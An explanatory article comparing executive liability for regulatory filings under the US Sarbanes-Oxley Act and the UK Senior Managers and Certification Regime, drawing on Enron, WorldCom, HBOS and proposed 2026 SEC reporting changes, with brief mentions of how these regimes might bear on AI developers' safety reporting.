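# Personal liability of executives for regulatory filings under Sarbanes-Oxley and the UK Senior Managers Regime

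## Why make a named executive answer for a company's filing?

Executive liability for regulatory filings means that a named person, and not only the company, answers for the truth of what the company tells a regulator or its investors. The two main legal regimes are in the United States and the United Kingdom. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company to sign a certification that a filing is accurate and that the controls behind it work. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes a named senior manager answer for each main area of a financial firm. It began in 2016 and now covers almost all regulated financial firms, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*. (The "certification" in its name is a yearly check on more junior staff, unrelated to filings.) Both regimes followed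 scandals in which executives said they had not known what their companies were doing. Lawmakers who want truthful safety reports from AI developers now have to decide whether to copy either one.

### Filings, material misstatements and who is liable

A regulatory filing is a document that a company must by law send to a public authority, usually in a set form and by a set date. Listed companies in the US send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) an annual report on Form 10-K, quarterly reports on Form 10-Q and notices of important events on Form 8-K, all of which investors can read. Other filings are mainly for a supervisor. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) describes how US bank holding companies send quarterly accounts to the Federal Reserve, whose staff review them and spot-check the underlying figures. Such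 close checking is unusual. An outside auditor examines a listed company's annual accounts, but works largely from records that the company supplies, and everyone else has to rely on what the company reports.

Filings often contain errors, but most are unimportant. The law is concerned with material misstatements, which are false statements or omissions important enough to affect a reasonable reader's decision. A wrong street address is not material, but a small error in a sum may be if it turns a loss into a profit. An omission counts when it makes the remaining statements misleading, even if they are true.

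The company has the duty to file, so liability falls first on the company. Since a company acts only through people, courts attribute to it much of what its staff do in their jobs. This makes companies fairly easy to punish, but a company cannot be imprisoned, and when it is fined, its shareholders bear the cost. In an accounting fraud, those shareholders are often the people the false filing deceived.

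To punish an individual, a prosecutor or regulator normally has to show what that person did or failed to do, and in what state of mind. This is hard in a large organisation, even when nobody intends it to be, because one employee books the entry, another approves it, a committee reviews a summary, and the person at the top sees a total. The company can be plainly at fault while each person in the chain has a plausible defence.

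### Four states of mind

Suppose a company reports annual revenue of $500 million, including $40 million from a contract the customer has cancelled. The finance chief signs the report.

The finance chief is negligent if she did not know about the cancellation but a competent one would have found out, perhaps by asking whether anyone had compared the contract list with the customers' letters. She is reckless if the sales director had warned her that the customer was probably leaving and she signed without checking, because she saw a serious risk and took it anyway. She acts knowingly if she had read the cancellation letter. She acts wilfully if she had read the letter and signed to deceive investors, knowing that this was wrong.

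The difference between knowledge and wilfulness seems small, and statutes define it differently. A finance chief who has read the letter might still honestly but mistakenly believe that accounting rules let her count the revenue until the year ends. She knows the fact without knowing that she is doing anything wrong. The distinction came up in the prosecution of Mark Kaiser, an executive at a food distributor. According to the appeals judge, Pooler, the government accused him of a conspiracy that included false filings with the SEC. SEC Actions' *The Intent Element in a Criminal Securities Case* reports that the appeals court accepted the trial judge's instruction on intent because it let jurors convict only if they concluded that Kaiser knew his acts were wrongful.

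Conscious avoidance falls between recklessness and knowledge, but US courts let a jury treat it as knowledge. An example would be the finance chief guessing what is in an envelope from the customer and telling her assistant to file it unopened. The test, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Little* (2020), is whether the defendant was "aware of a high probability" of the fact and deliberately avoided confirming it. (The Second Circuit is the federal appeals court for New York, where many securities cases end up.) The doctrine does not cover an executive who never suspected anything because she took no interest. She is merely negligent, and criminal charges over false filings generally require more than negligence.

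### Enron, WorldCom and the order to swear

Enron was an energy trader and, according to its directors, the seventh largest corporation in America. In October 2001 it announced a $544 million charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, both arising from deals with a partnership that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had created and managed. It went bankrupt before the end of the year. Jeffrey Skilling, who had been chief executive for six months of 2001, appeared before a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives on 7 February 2002. He told its members that he was not aware of any improper arrangement to hide liabilities and that the accounts had been accurate "as far as I knew". PBS (2002) reported that several other executives declined to testify.

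Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the board's audit committee, testified that day that the committee had relied on management and on the auditor, Arthur Andersen. "We are not detectives," he wrote in his prepared statement. Herbert Winokur, who chaired the finance committee, also testified. He described elaborate controls under which the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer were to review every deal with Fastow's partnerships, and the chief executive or a delegate was to approve it. Skilling said he had believed that adequate controls were in place and that people were complying with them. Each witness therefore pointed to a safeguard that somebody else operated. All of them had strong reasons to plead ignorance, and a jury convicted Skilling in 2006, so their accounts of what they knew should be treated with caution. But the structure they described did exist. Winokur also noted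 that Enron already required its employees to certify every year that they had complied with its code of conduct, which is a reason not to expect much from signatures alone.

WorldCom's fraud was much simpler. The telecommunications company's largest expense was the rent it paid for space on other companies' networks. Rent is an operating cost, which reduces profit at once, whereas a company spreads the cost of an investment over years. From the first quarter of 2001 to the first quarter of 2002, WorldCom's accountants recorded part of the rent as an investment. The quarterly sums in the appeals court's opinion, *United States v. Ebbers* (Winter, 2006), add up to roughly $3.8 billion. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, told the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, that the reallocation "wasn't right". Ebbers answered that they had to hit the numbers. WorldCom disclosed the fraud on 25 June 2002,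 and its shares lost 90% of their value.

At trial Ebbers said that he had left money matters to Sullivan and thought of himself as more of a coach. "I don't know finance and accounting," he testified, according to JURIST's *WorldCom’s Ebbers testifies he did not understand accounting, finance* (2005). His testimony is a clear example of the defence Congress had in mind when it passed Sarbanes-Oxley, although he gave it two and a half years later. The jury convicted him on all nine counts, seven of them for false filings, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years. He argued on appeal that the judge should not have instructed the jury on conscious avoidance, but the appeal court rejected that argument.

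Ebbers's conviction complicates the case for personal certification. He committed his crimes before the Act existed and was sentenced to 25 years under statutes that already punished false filings. Prosecutors needed testimony from Sullivan, who had been present for the conversations and was willing to describe them. A mandatory signature is meant for cases where no such witness comes forward. It establishes that an executive took responsibility for a particular text on a particular day, though it cannot prove what he knew. It also gives him a reason to ask questions before he signs.

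President Bush had made roughly this argument months before WorldCom collapsed. In a speech on 7 March 2002 (CNN, *Bush Speaks at Washington Hilton*, 2002), he complained that a chief executive's signature on the annual accounts was "nominal" and given merely on the company's behalf, and said that it should become a personal certification. The White House (2002) published a plan under which chief executives would "personally vouch" for their companies' disclosures, and on 14 June the SEC proposed rules to that effect. Because rules take time, the agency used a faster instrument on 27 June, two days after WorldCom's disclosure.

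Order 4-460 was formally part of an SEC investigation into the accounts of companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion. The SEC used its investigative powers to demand sworn statements from each company's chief executive and finance chief. Each officer had to swear either to a text the SEC had drafted or to a description of the facts that would make that text incorrect. Officers also had to declare whether they had reviewed their statements with the board's audit committee. Most companies had until 14 August 2002 to comply.

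The SEC's *Statement Under Oath of Principal Executive Officer and Principal Financial Officer* (2002) set the wording of an oath covering a company's latest annual report and its main filings since. The officer swore, "to the best of my knowledge", that none of them contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted a material fact that readers needed in order not to be misled. This knowledge qualifier limits what signers vouch for to what they know. An honest executive could hardly swear without one, since nobody can personally verify the accounts of a company with tens of thousands of staff. But it also lets executives use some of the ignorance that the oath was supposed to rule out as an excuse.

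The SEC was otherwise strict, as its *Frequently Asked Questions About Commission Order No. 4-460* (2002) shows. The order bound the officers of 947 companies, not the companies themselves. Each officer had to submit a separate statement, and an executive who had just taken over had to swear to reports that a predecessor had filed. If an officer altered the wording, even by adding "as defined below", or included a cover letter with reservations, the SEC would treat the statement as an admission that the standard text was incorrect and would expect an explanation. In its press release, the SEC (2002) warned that officers who certified falsely would face personal liability, although the order, as Hirtle points out, set no penalties of its own and presumably relied on those already in securities law.

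Nearly all the executives signed. Of 691 companies with an August deadline, the SEC flagged 16, including Enron, WorldCom and Adelphia, according to CNN/Money's *SEC's not-so-sweet 16* (2002). Hirtle notes that every company that failed to certify was either in bankruptcy or known to have accounting problems, and that share prices on the whole did not react. The order therefore did very little to uncover hidden fraud. There is slightly better evidence that it made some executives check their companies' accounts more carefully, since CNN/Money counted a handful of companies, including the lender Household International, that corrected published results because of the process. By then Congress had written a permanent certification requirement for all listed companies into Sarbanes-Oxley.

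### One banker

In Britain, a banking crisis exposed the same problem. The cash that taxpayers put into failing banks after 2007 peaked at £133 billion. In the Lords debate *Banking*, Lord Turnbull (2013) said that regulators had fined one senior banker and taken no action against any chief executive.

The one banker was Peter Cummings, former head of corporate lending at HBOS. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, fined him £500,000 and banned him for life for failing to "exercise due skill, care and diligence" in running his division, as *FSA fine for Cummings signals greater focus on individual culpability* reported. That failure is negligence in the terms used above. Regulators who discipline professionals can act on negligence, though a criminal prosecutor usually cannot, so the standard of fault does not explain why Cummings was the only one. Part of the explanation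 comes from Green, who later reviewed the FSA's handling of HBOS. Green observed that enforcement starts with an investigation, and that the FSA had investigated no other former senior manager in the period under review. Cummings may also have been easier to pursue because he ran a clearly defined division, which made it obvious who was responsible for its losses.

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after traders' manipulation of Libor, a benchmark interest rate, came to light. The commission's final report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), accused top bankers of "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Under the rules then in force, regulators approved people before they took up important posts, but did little to set out what each was responsible for afterwards. When something went wrong, investigators could not hold any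 one person responsible for a decision that a committee had made, a problem the report called an "accountability firewall". Turnbull, who had sat on the commission, called this the Macavity defence, after T. S. Eliot's cat, who is never at the scene of the crime.

The commission concluded that responsibility "too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". It proposed that banks assign every key activity and key risk in advance to a specific senior person, who would formally accept responsibility for it. Boards and committees could still make decisions, and managers could still delegate tasks, but the assigned person would remain responsible. Anyone leaving such a post would write a handover certificate for their successor. If regulators took successful action against the bank, the person responsible would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. For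 the worst cases, the commission proposed a new crime of reckless misconduct, with prison as a possible sentence.

The government endorsed the commission's main findings, and the Bank of England adopted the sentence about diffused responsibility as the principle behind the new regime. The commission's proposal that managers should have to prove they took reasonable steps is not part of current law, which requires the regulator to prove that they did not.

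### Signing a document or owning an area

The US regime holds executives responsible for a document they signed, while the UK regime holds them responsible for an area of the business. In the case of the cancelled contract, the US finance chief signed the report that contains the $40 million, so an investigator starts with that report and asks what she knew on the day she signed it. The sales director, who knew more than she did, has certified nothing to the SEC. If the company were a British bank, the investigator could start without any signature on the filing. The bank's own records would show which senior manager was responsible for the part of the business where the error arose, and the investigator would ask whether that manager had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Not knowing about the cancellation would be a poor defence for someone whose job was to make sure that such news reached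 the accounts.

The British approach extends to failures that never appear in a filing, and to managers who were careless but not dishonest. However, its standard is less precise. A court can compare the statement a US executive swore to or certified with the facts, whereas a UK regulator has to persuade a tribunal that a reasonable manager would have done something this one did not. People in the same industry can disagree about what a reasonable manager would have done.

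## What do executives sign under Sarbanes-Oxley?

The chief executive and chief financial officer of a US listed company each sign two certifications with every annual and quarterly report. The longer one, under section 302 of the Act, mostly records what the signer has done, such as reading the report and testing the controls. The other, under section 906, is often a single sentence, but an officer who signs it falsely can go to prison for up to 20 years. The two overlap because Congress took them from separate proposals in the summer of 2002 and did not reconcile the wording.

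### Section 302, paragraph by paragraph

In section 302 (15 U.S.C. § 7241), Congress gave the SEC 30 days to require the certification by rule. The SEC adopted Rules 13a-14 and 15d-14, which impose the same duty on two groups of reporting companies, and a standard text that officers may not reword. The statute lists six things the officer must certify.

In paragraph (1), the officer states that they have reviewed the report. According to FindLaw, this means having read and understood the entire filing, which can run to several hundred pages for a large bank. Because the statement is about the officer's own conduct, an officer who signs without reading the report has made a false statement even if the report is accurate.

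Under paragraph (2), the officer certifies that, based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement. This is close to the oath the SEC demanded under Order 4-460, and it covers the whole report, including unaudited passages on lawsuits and business risks. Under paragraph (3), which covers only the accounts and other financial information, the officer certifies, again based on the officer's knowledge, that they "fairly present in all material respects" the company's condition and results.

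In paragraph (4), the officers certify that they are responsible for what the statute calls "internal controls", that they designed these controls so that material information from elsewhere in the company reaches the signers, that they evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and that the report contains their conclusions. Accountants already used "internal controls" to mean bookkeeping safeguards, such as having two people approve a payment. The SEC thought Congress meant something wider, so it coined the term "disclosure controls" for the procedures that bring the signers any information the company must report, financial or not. This could include news of a factory fire or a regulator's letter. Internal control over financial reporting is narrower and is meant to keep the accounts reliable. The SEC's certification text now covers both, and officers evaluate disclosure controls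 as of the last day of the reporting period.

Under paragraph (5), the officers certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about material weaknesses and significant deficiencies in the controls, and about certain frauds. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. A significant deficiency is less serious but still deserves the committee's attention. The officers must disclose any fraud, "whether or not material", by management or by anyone with a significant role in the controls. A controller's $300 of padded expenses must therefore be disclosed, while a warehouse worker's theft of $300,000 of stock may not have to be. The drafters evidently cared more about who could corrupt the accounts than about the sums. Under paragraph (6), the officers indicate whether the controls have changed significantly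 since the evaluation.

Only paragraphs (2) and (3) contain the knowledge qualifier. The rest state what the signer did. A finance chief can still honestly not know that a figure is false, but she can hardly claim not to know whether she evaluated the controls or whether the company has a system for finding false figures. These statements are the Act's main means of countering the defences that Skilling and Ebbers offered.

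### "Fairly present"

An auditor's opinion normally states that the accounts present the company's position fairly "in conformity with" US generally accepted accounting principles, but paragraph (3) omits that phrase. When the SEC adopted its rule in August 2002, it explained that Congress had intended a broader standard of overall accuracy and completeness. An officer therefore has to consider whether the company chose suitable accounting policies and applied them correctly, and whether investors need further information to understand what happened.

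Suppose a company repays its bank loans on the last day of every quarter and borrows the money again the next morning. Its balance sheet can follow the accounting rules and still show almost no debt, because it covers only the last day of the quarter. A finance chief who knew about the practice, and knew that the report did not mention it, would have trouble certifying that the accounts fairly presented the company's financial condition.

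The idea that accounts can meet professional standards and still fail to give a fair picture is older than the Act. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of three auditors although eight expert accountants had testified that the accounts met professional standards. The court treated that testimony as persuasive but not conclusive, and left the jury to decide whether the accounts as a whole were fair.

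This standard is less precise than the accounting rules. A finance chief can look up when to record a sale, but not how much explanation is enough. Complying with the rules also remains her best defence, because a prosecutor who concedes that she complied has to convince a jury that she knew technically correct accounts were misleading.

### Section 906 and its two criminal tiers

Section 906 is a criminal statute, codified among the fraud offences in Title 18 of the U.S. Code as section 1350. It requires the chief executive and finance chief to certify in writing every periodic report that contains financial statements. They certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act, and that the information in it fairly presents, in all material respects, the company's financial condition and results.

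The drafting is careless. The text refers to the "Securities Exchange Act pf 1934", a misprint still in the statute book. The heading is "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports", yet the section penalizes only false certification. The words "in all material respects" apply only to the second half of the certification, so on a literal reading the officer certifies that the report meets every requirement, however trivial. The certification isn't limited to what the officer knows either, although some officers add "to my knowledge" to the text they sign.

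The penalties apply only to an officer who certifies a report "knowing" that it does not meet the requirements. The maximum is a $1 million fine, 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer also "willfully certifies" the report, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

It is unclear who would commit only the lower-tier, 10-year offence. In some parts of securities law, acting wilfully means only acting on purpose. On that reading, practically anyone who knowingly certifies a false report does so wilfully, and the lower tier is redundant. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. In criminal cases they more often take wilfulness to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, or at least wrongful, as in the jury instruction at Kaiser's trial. The lower tier would then apply to an officer who knows that the report is deficient but does not realise that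 certifying it is wrong. Few executives could plausibly claim that, because the certification states that the report is not deficient.

An officer who sincerely believes that the rules allow an accounting entry does not commit the lower-tier offence either, because the officer does not know that the report breaks any requirement. The two tiers are perhaps most useful in plea bargaining, where a prosecutor can charge the 20-year offence and accept a guilty plea to the lesser one.

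Both offences require knowledge, but a jury may treat conscious avoidance as knowledge here too. The Supreme Court calls this wilful blindness. Its test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that criminal courts have since followed, is much the same as the Second Circuit's. A finance chief who suspects that one region has inflated its sales, and tells its controller to keep the details from her, could therefore count as knowing. A prosecutor would still have to prove wilfulness for the higher tier, though a jury might infer it from the same instruction. The instruction would also contradict her section 302 certification, which states that she designed the controls to bring such details to her.

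Section 302 has no penalties of its own. A false certification under it breaks an SEC rule, and the SEC can sue the officer for a fine and a ban on running listed companies. If the breach was wilful, prosecutors can also use the general criminal provision of the Securities Exchange Act. Its maximum penalties for individuals, a $5 million fine and 20 years in prison, match the higher tier of section 906, so section 906 added less to executives' criminal exposure than one would expect from its penalties alone.

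| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports covered | Annual and quarterly reports | Every periodic report containing financial statements |
| What the officer certifies | Has reviewed the report; no material misstatement; accounts fairly present the company's condition; controls designed and evaluated; weaknesses and fraud disclosed to auditors and audit committee | Report "fully complies" with reporting requirements; information fairly presents the company's condition |
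| Knowledge qualifier | On accuracy and fair presentation only | None in the statute |
| State of mind | None set in the section; wilfulness for a criminal charge under the general provision | Knowing (lower tier); knowing and wilful (higher tier) |
| Enforcer | SEC; Justice Department if wilful | Justice Department |
| Maximum penalty | Civil fine and ban; $5 million and 20 years under the general provision | $1 million and 10 years; $5 million and 20 years if wilful |

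### What stands behind the signature

Both certifications depend on other people's work. In 2002 the SEC recommended that each company set up a disclosure committee, with members such as the controller, the general counsel and the head of investor relations. The committee reads drafts of the report, decides what is material and asks each department what has changed.

Many companies also use sub-certification, in which the head of a division signs an internal assurance that its figures are right and that she has passed on everything relevant. Her own managers have often signed similar forms for her first. Sub-certification is not a legal requirement, and it does not shift responsibility, since only the two top officers certify anything to the SEC. But it lets the company question people who may know of problems and keep a record of their answers. The risk is that the finance chief will treat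 the signed forms as evidence that the accounts are right, even if each manager signed only because the person below had signed and nobody checked the figures.

Section 404 adds a yearly test of internal control over financial reporting. Under section 404(a), management reports whether those controls were effective at year-end, and it may not call them effective if it finds even one material weakness. Under section 404(b), the outside auditor audits the controls and gives its own opinion. Smaller companies, which the SEC classes as "non-accelerated filers", do not need the auditor's opinion, as the accounting firm Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* explains.

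Under section 304, the chief executive and finance chief must repay some of their pay if misconduct leads to a material breach of the reporting requirements and the company has to restate its accounts. They owe any bonus, incentive pay or share award they received in the 12 months after the faulty document came out, plus any profit from selling the company's shares in that time. The statute does not specify whose misconduct counts, and courts have let the SEC pursue officers who did nothing wrong themselves. Section 304 therefore applies to an officer who did not know the filing was faulty, while section 906 does not. Since 2023, stock-exchange rules have also made companies recover incentive pay that executives earned on wrong figures, even without misconduct.

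### One contract, from the sales office to the signed report

A hypothetical software company is about to report quarterly revenue of $200 million and a profit of $9 million. On 28 March, a saleswoman in its Denver office closes a $12 million licence. The contract looks final, but she has promised by email that the customer can cancel without charge until the middle of June, so the company should not record the revenue yet. Her bonus depends on the quarter's results, so she files the contract and keeps the email to herself. Without the $12 million, the company lost about $3 million that quarter.

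Her manager has the first chance to catch this. Software companies commonly have sales staff confirm in writing each quarter that they have made no side agreements. Some people who would stay silent won't sign a false statement, but this saleswoman signs. In the revenue department, an accountant checks the contract against a checklist and finds nothing odd except the date, three days before the quarter ends. If the company's procedure is to confirm the terms of large, late deals with the customer, the accountant will probably discover the error, because the customer has no reason to hide the email. Without that procedure, the accountant records the sale.

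In April the regional finance director notices that the customer has neither paid nor installed the software. He has to sign a sub-certification that includes a question about unusual terms. He can phone the customer, attach a note about his doubts, or just sign. Early in May the disclosure committee looks at a list of the quarter's largest contracts, and somebody could ask why this one has no installation date. The outside auditor only reviews quarterly accounts, mostly by questioning management and comparing the figures with earlier periods, and would probably miss the problem. The auditor is more likely to catch it in the full audit next winter, which includes writing to customers, but by then investors will have had the false profit figure for months.

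The chief executive and finance chief sign around 10 May, after every good chance to catch the error has passed. If nobody raised a doubt, the finance chief's certification under paragraph (2) is true, because it is limited to her knowledge, and she has committed no crime under section 906. Her certification under paragraph (4) is true only if she evaluated the controls, and an investigator would ask why they didn't require anyone to write to the customer. If the regional director's note reached her and, without looking into it, she told him to withdraw it, a jury could find her wilfully blind. If the company later restates the quarter, section 304 applies to her and the chief executive in all these cases, because the saleswoman's misconduct is enough to trigger it.

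### Signing twice a year instead of four times

Two SEC proposals from May 2026 would change how often officers sign the certifications and who else checks the controls, but would not change the wording of the certifications.

US companies have filed quarterly reports since 1970. In September 2025 President Trump called for six-month reporting instead, and on 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed it as an option (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). A company could tick a box on its annual report to replace its three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Proposes to Ease Reporting Burden for Public Companies with Semiannual Reporting*, the same two officers would have to certify the new form. Each would then sign for two periodic reports a year instead of four. Read literally,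 section 302 covers only "annual or quarterly" reports, so its certification would be required on Form 10-S only by SEC rules, which the agency can amend without Congress. Section 906 would apply anyway, because it covers any periodic report with financial statements.

Cohen and colleagues expect that many companies that switch will still publish quarterly figures in earnings releases, at least at first, but officers do not certify these releases. In the Denver case, the false first-quarter profit would appear in a release in the spring, and the first certified report would follow in August. By then the customer's right to cancel would have lapsed. If the customer had kept the software, the $12 million would belong in the half-year total, and no officer would have certified a wrong figure. A deliberately false release is still securities fraud, but a prosecutor would have to prove it without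 a certification.

The SEC's proposal to make semiannual reporting optional for public companies has drawn more opposition than any previous federal rule proposal, according to Zach (2026) in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*. A group of Wharton professors argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. The SEC has asked whether it should restrict the option to smaller or newer companies, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*. The rule was still a proposal when the Wharton article appeared on 24 November.

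The other proposal, the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), would let more companies go without an auditor's opinion on the controls that their executives certify. The top class of filers now starts at $700 million of publicly held shares. The SEC would raise that to $2 billion, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories*, and companies below the threshold would not need the opinion. Weaver notes that management would still have to assess the controls. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* cites the SEC's estimate that 80.8% of about 6,000 companies would be exempt, many of which already are. Together they account for only 6.5% of publicly held shares by value, so most of the money invested in public companies would still be in those whose auditors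 test the controls.

Newly listed companies would be an exception. Regardless of size, they would not need an auditor's opinion on their controls for five years after going public, according to BDO's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status and Extend Disclosure and Reporting Accommodations*. A very large company now needs that opinion from its second annual report. Under the proposal, an AI developer that went public at a value of several hundred billion dollars could go five years without one, while its chief executive and finance chief certified the controls based only on management's own assessment.

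## How does the UK regime tie a manager to what a firm reports?

A UK regulator can fine a bank's finance chief who did not take reasonable steps to prevent an error in a regulatory return, even if she neither signed the return nor knew it was wrong. Parliament added this duty of responsibility to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 after the banking crisis. The duty relies on documents in which each firm records in advance which manager is responsible for what.

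Two bodies enforce the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how those same firms treat customers and behave in markets, and is the only regulator for most smaller financial firms.

### Three sets of rules

HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) divides the regime into the Senior Managers Regime, the Certification Regime and the Rules of Conduct. The Certification Regime is a yearly check on more junior staff who could seriously harm the firm or its customers, such as traders and mortgage advisers, and is unrelated to certifying filings. The firm gives a certificate to each person it finds fit for the job.

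Before 2016 the regulators had to approve many of these people themselves. The Treasury paper gave a figure of 35,000 approved people in banks and the largest investment firms. It estimated that the same firms would have 3,100 senior managers and 32,000 certified staff under the new regime. The regulators would vet only the senior managers, about a tenth as many people as before, so they could look at each more closely.

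The conduct rules apply to nearly everyone in a firm, but not to ancillary staff such as caterers. They require people to act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, and be open and cooperative with regulators. Senior managers must follow four further rules.

### From a job title to a responsibility

The regulators publish a list of senior management functions, including the chief executive, the finance chief, the chief risk officer, the head of internal audit, and the chairs of the board and its main committees. A firm that wants to fill one of these jobs first satisfies itself that the candidate is honest and competent, then applies for approval. The regulator has three months to decide.

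The firm attaches a statement of responsibilities to the application, setting out the parts of the business the candidate will answer for. Banks and other large firms also keep a responsibilities map, which shows how managers' responsibilities fit together and who reports to whom. A supervisor can use the map to look for activities that no manager has accepted responsibility for.

The regulators' rules list prescribed responsibilities, and a bank must assign each one to a senior manager. One covers the production and integrity of the bank's financial information and regulatory reporting, and the chief financial officer usually holds it. It is the nearest UK counterpart to a Sarbanes-Oxley certification, but the manager accepts it once, on taking the job, rather than signing with each filing.

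If a regulatory return is wrong, a British finance chief cannot easily blame someone else, as the Enron witnesses did, because her statement of responsibilities covers the return. She could still argue that it was wrong even though she had done her job properly, and the duty of responsibility is designed to test that argument.

### The duty of responsibility

Section 66A of the Act, entitled *Misconduct* and last amended in 2020, gives the FCA three grounds for punishing an individual. One is a breach of the conduct rules. Another is being "knowingly concerned" in a breach by the firm, which means taking part in it while aware of the facts. Both existed in similar form under the old system. The duty of responsibility was new, and it applies only to senior managers. The FCA has to show that:

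- the firm broke a regulatory requirement while the person was a senior manager there;
- the person was at that time responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred; and
- the person did not take the steps that someone in that position "could reasonably be expected to take" to avoid the breach or stop it continuing.

Section 66B contains the same test for the PRA.

The firm must have committed a breach, though it need not be deliberate or even serious. A finance chief whose controls are very poor but whose returns happen to be accurate has not failed in this duty, although she may have broken a conduct rule. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she would have to evaluate those controls every quarter, whether or not the returns were accurate.

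The statement of responsibilities is strong but not conclusive evidence of who was responsible for an area. The statutory test is who was actually responsible, so a manager who had taken over an area informally could be liable for it.

Most of the argument in a contested case would be about whether the manager took reasonable steps. Under their guidance, the regulators consider what a competent manager in the same job would have done at the time, without hindsight. They also consider what the manager knew or should have known, whether she delegated to somebody suitable and then checked on them, and how she reacted to warnings. A manager three weeks into the job gets more latitude than one who has held it for three years. The PRA has published a supervisory statement on how it expects to apply section 66B, and managers keep minutes, emails and handover notes with such guidance in mind.

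A regulator only has to prove that the manager was negligent, not that they knew about the problem. Mark Garnier, a Conservative MP who had sat on the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, thought this was the main improvement. He told the Commons that the old rules had in effect forced senior managers to "create ignorance" of what was happening in their institutions (Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [Lords]* (2016)). The FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* describes disciplinary action against senior managers as one of the regulator's key tools for deterring breaches, but the law firm HSF Kramer reported in 2026 that there had been no cases under this duty.

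### Why Parliament dropped the reversed burden of proof

The duty that Parliament passed in 2013 was harsher. Once a regulator had shown a breach in her area, a manager would have had to prove that she had taken reasonable steps, as the Parliamentary Commission had proposed. The government, the PRA and the FCA had all supported this reversal of the burden of proof, according to New Law Journal. On 15 October 2015, less than five months before it was due to take effect, the Treasury announced that it would drop the reversal.

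Critics had called the rule "guilty until proven innocent". Being unaware of wrongdoing would not have been a defence unless the manager had taken reasonable steps, and the penalty would have been a regulator's fine or suspension, not a criminal conviction. City AM's *Treasury backs down on controversial guilty until proven innocent rule for bankers* wrongly reported that bankers would have had to prove they were unaware of wrongdoing or face prosecution.

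The government's official reason for dropping the reversed burden of proof was that it had decided to extend the regime to the whole financial industry. In its 2015 paper, the Treasury counted 340 banks and large investment firms, compared with 17,200 other investment firms and 42,000 consumer credit firms, most of them small. Some credit unions had volunteers in their top jobs. The Treasury thought it disproportionate to make such people prove their innocence. Harriett Baldwin, the minister who presented the bill, told MPs that keeping the reversal for banks alone would raise "serious questions of fairness and competition".

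That argument is not very convincing, because the regulators already had stricter rules for large banks than for small firms. The doubts of Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, probably mattered more. He told the Treasury Committee that the power raised legal questions over human rights, and that he did not want to have to admit later that the regulators could not enforce it. European human rights law protects the presumption of innocence, and courts sometimes treat a large regulatory fine as a criminal penalty. Bailey also feared that managers would respond with box-ticking. Andrew Tyrie, who had chaired the Parliamentary Commission, said the regulators' evidence had surprised his colleagues on the Treasury Committee, and that many of them would otherwise have taken a different view.

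The Labour opposition asked the Commons to reject the bill, partly because of this change. According to Hansard, George Kerevan of the Scottish National Party objected that regulators had been implicated in repeated failures, and wanted the onus to fall on the bankers. His objection had some merit, because a regulator that missed a problem for two years may be reluctant to prove that a competent manager would have spotted it in six months.

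The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. If no record shows whether the finance chief ever questioned a figure, she would probably win under the present wording but would probably have lost under the 2013 wording. Parliament made the change in section 25 of the *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016*, which added the failure to take reasonable steps to what a regulator must show. The amended duty took effect on 10 May 2016. The rest of the regime had started on 7 March, so bank managers had no duty of responsibility for its first two months, and the reversed burden in the 2013 wording never applied to anyone.

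### Disclosure to regulators, and two crimes

One of the four extra conduct rules for senior managers requires them to disclose anything the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect to be told. They have to volunteer this information, whereas ordinary staff mostly have to be honest when a regulator asks them something. A finance chief who discovers in May that the March return was wrong breaks this rule if she keeps quiet, even if she had done everything right until then.

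Section 398 of the 2000 Act makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly give a regulator materially false or misleading information while purporting to comply with a requirement under the Act. If a company commits the offence, section 400 makes an officer guilty too if they consented to it, connived at it or allowed it through neglect. This is broader than section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which requires knowledge, but the punishment is much lighter because a court can only impose a fine. A finance chief who deliberately sends the PRA a false capital return cannot go to prison for that offence, although prosecutors could charge her with fraud if she meant to profit or to cause someone a loss.

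Section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 made it an offence, punishable by prison, for a senior manager to cause a bank to fail. The offence developed from the Parliamentary Commission's proposal for a crime of reckless misconduct. A senior manager commits it by taking or agreeing to a decision, or failing to prevent one, while aware that it may cause the bank to fail. The manager's conduct must also fall far below what one could reasonably expect, and the decision must cause the failure. Causation would be hard to prove because banks tend to fail in recessions, when there are many other possible causes. The offence concerns business decisions, so a false return would matter mainly as evidence that the manager knew how much trouble the bank was in.

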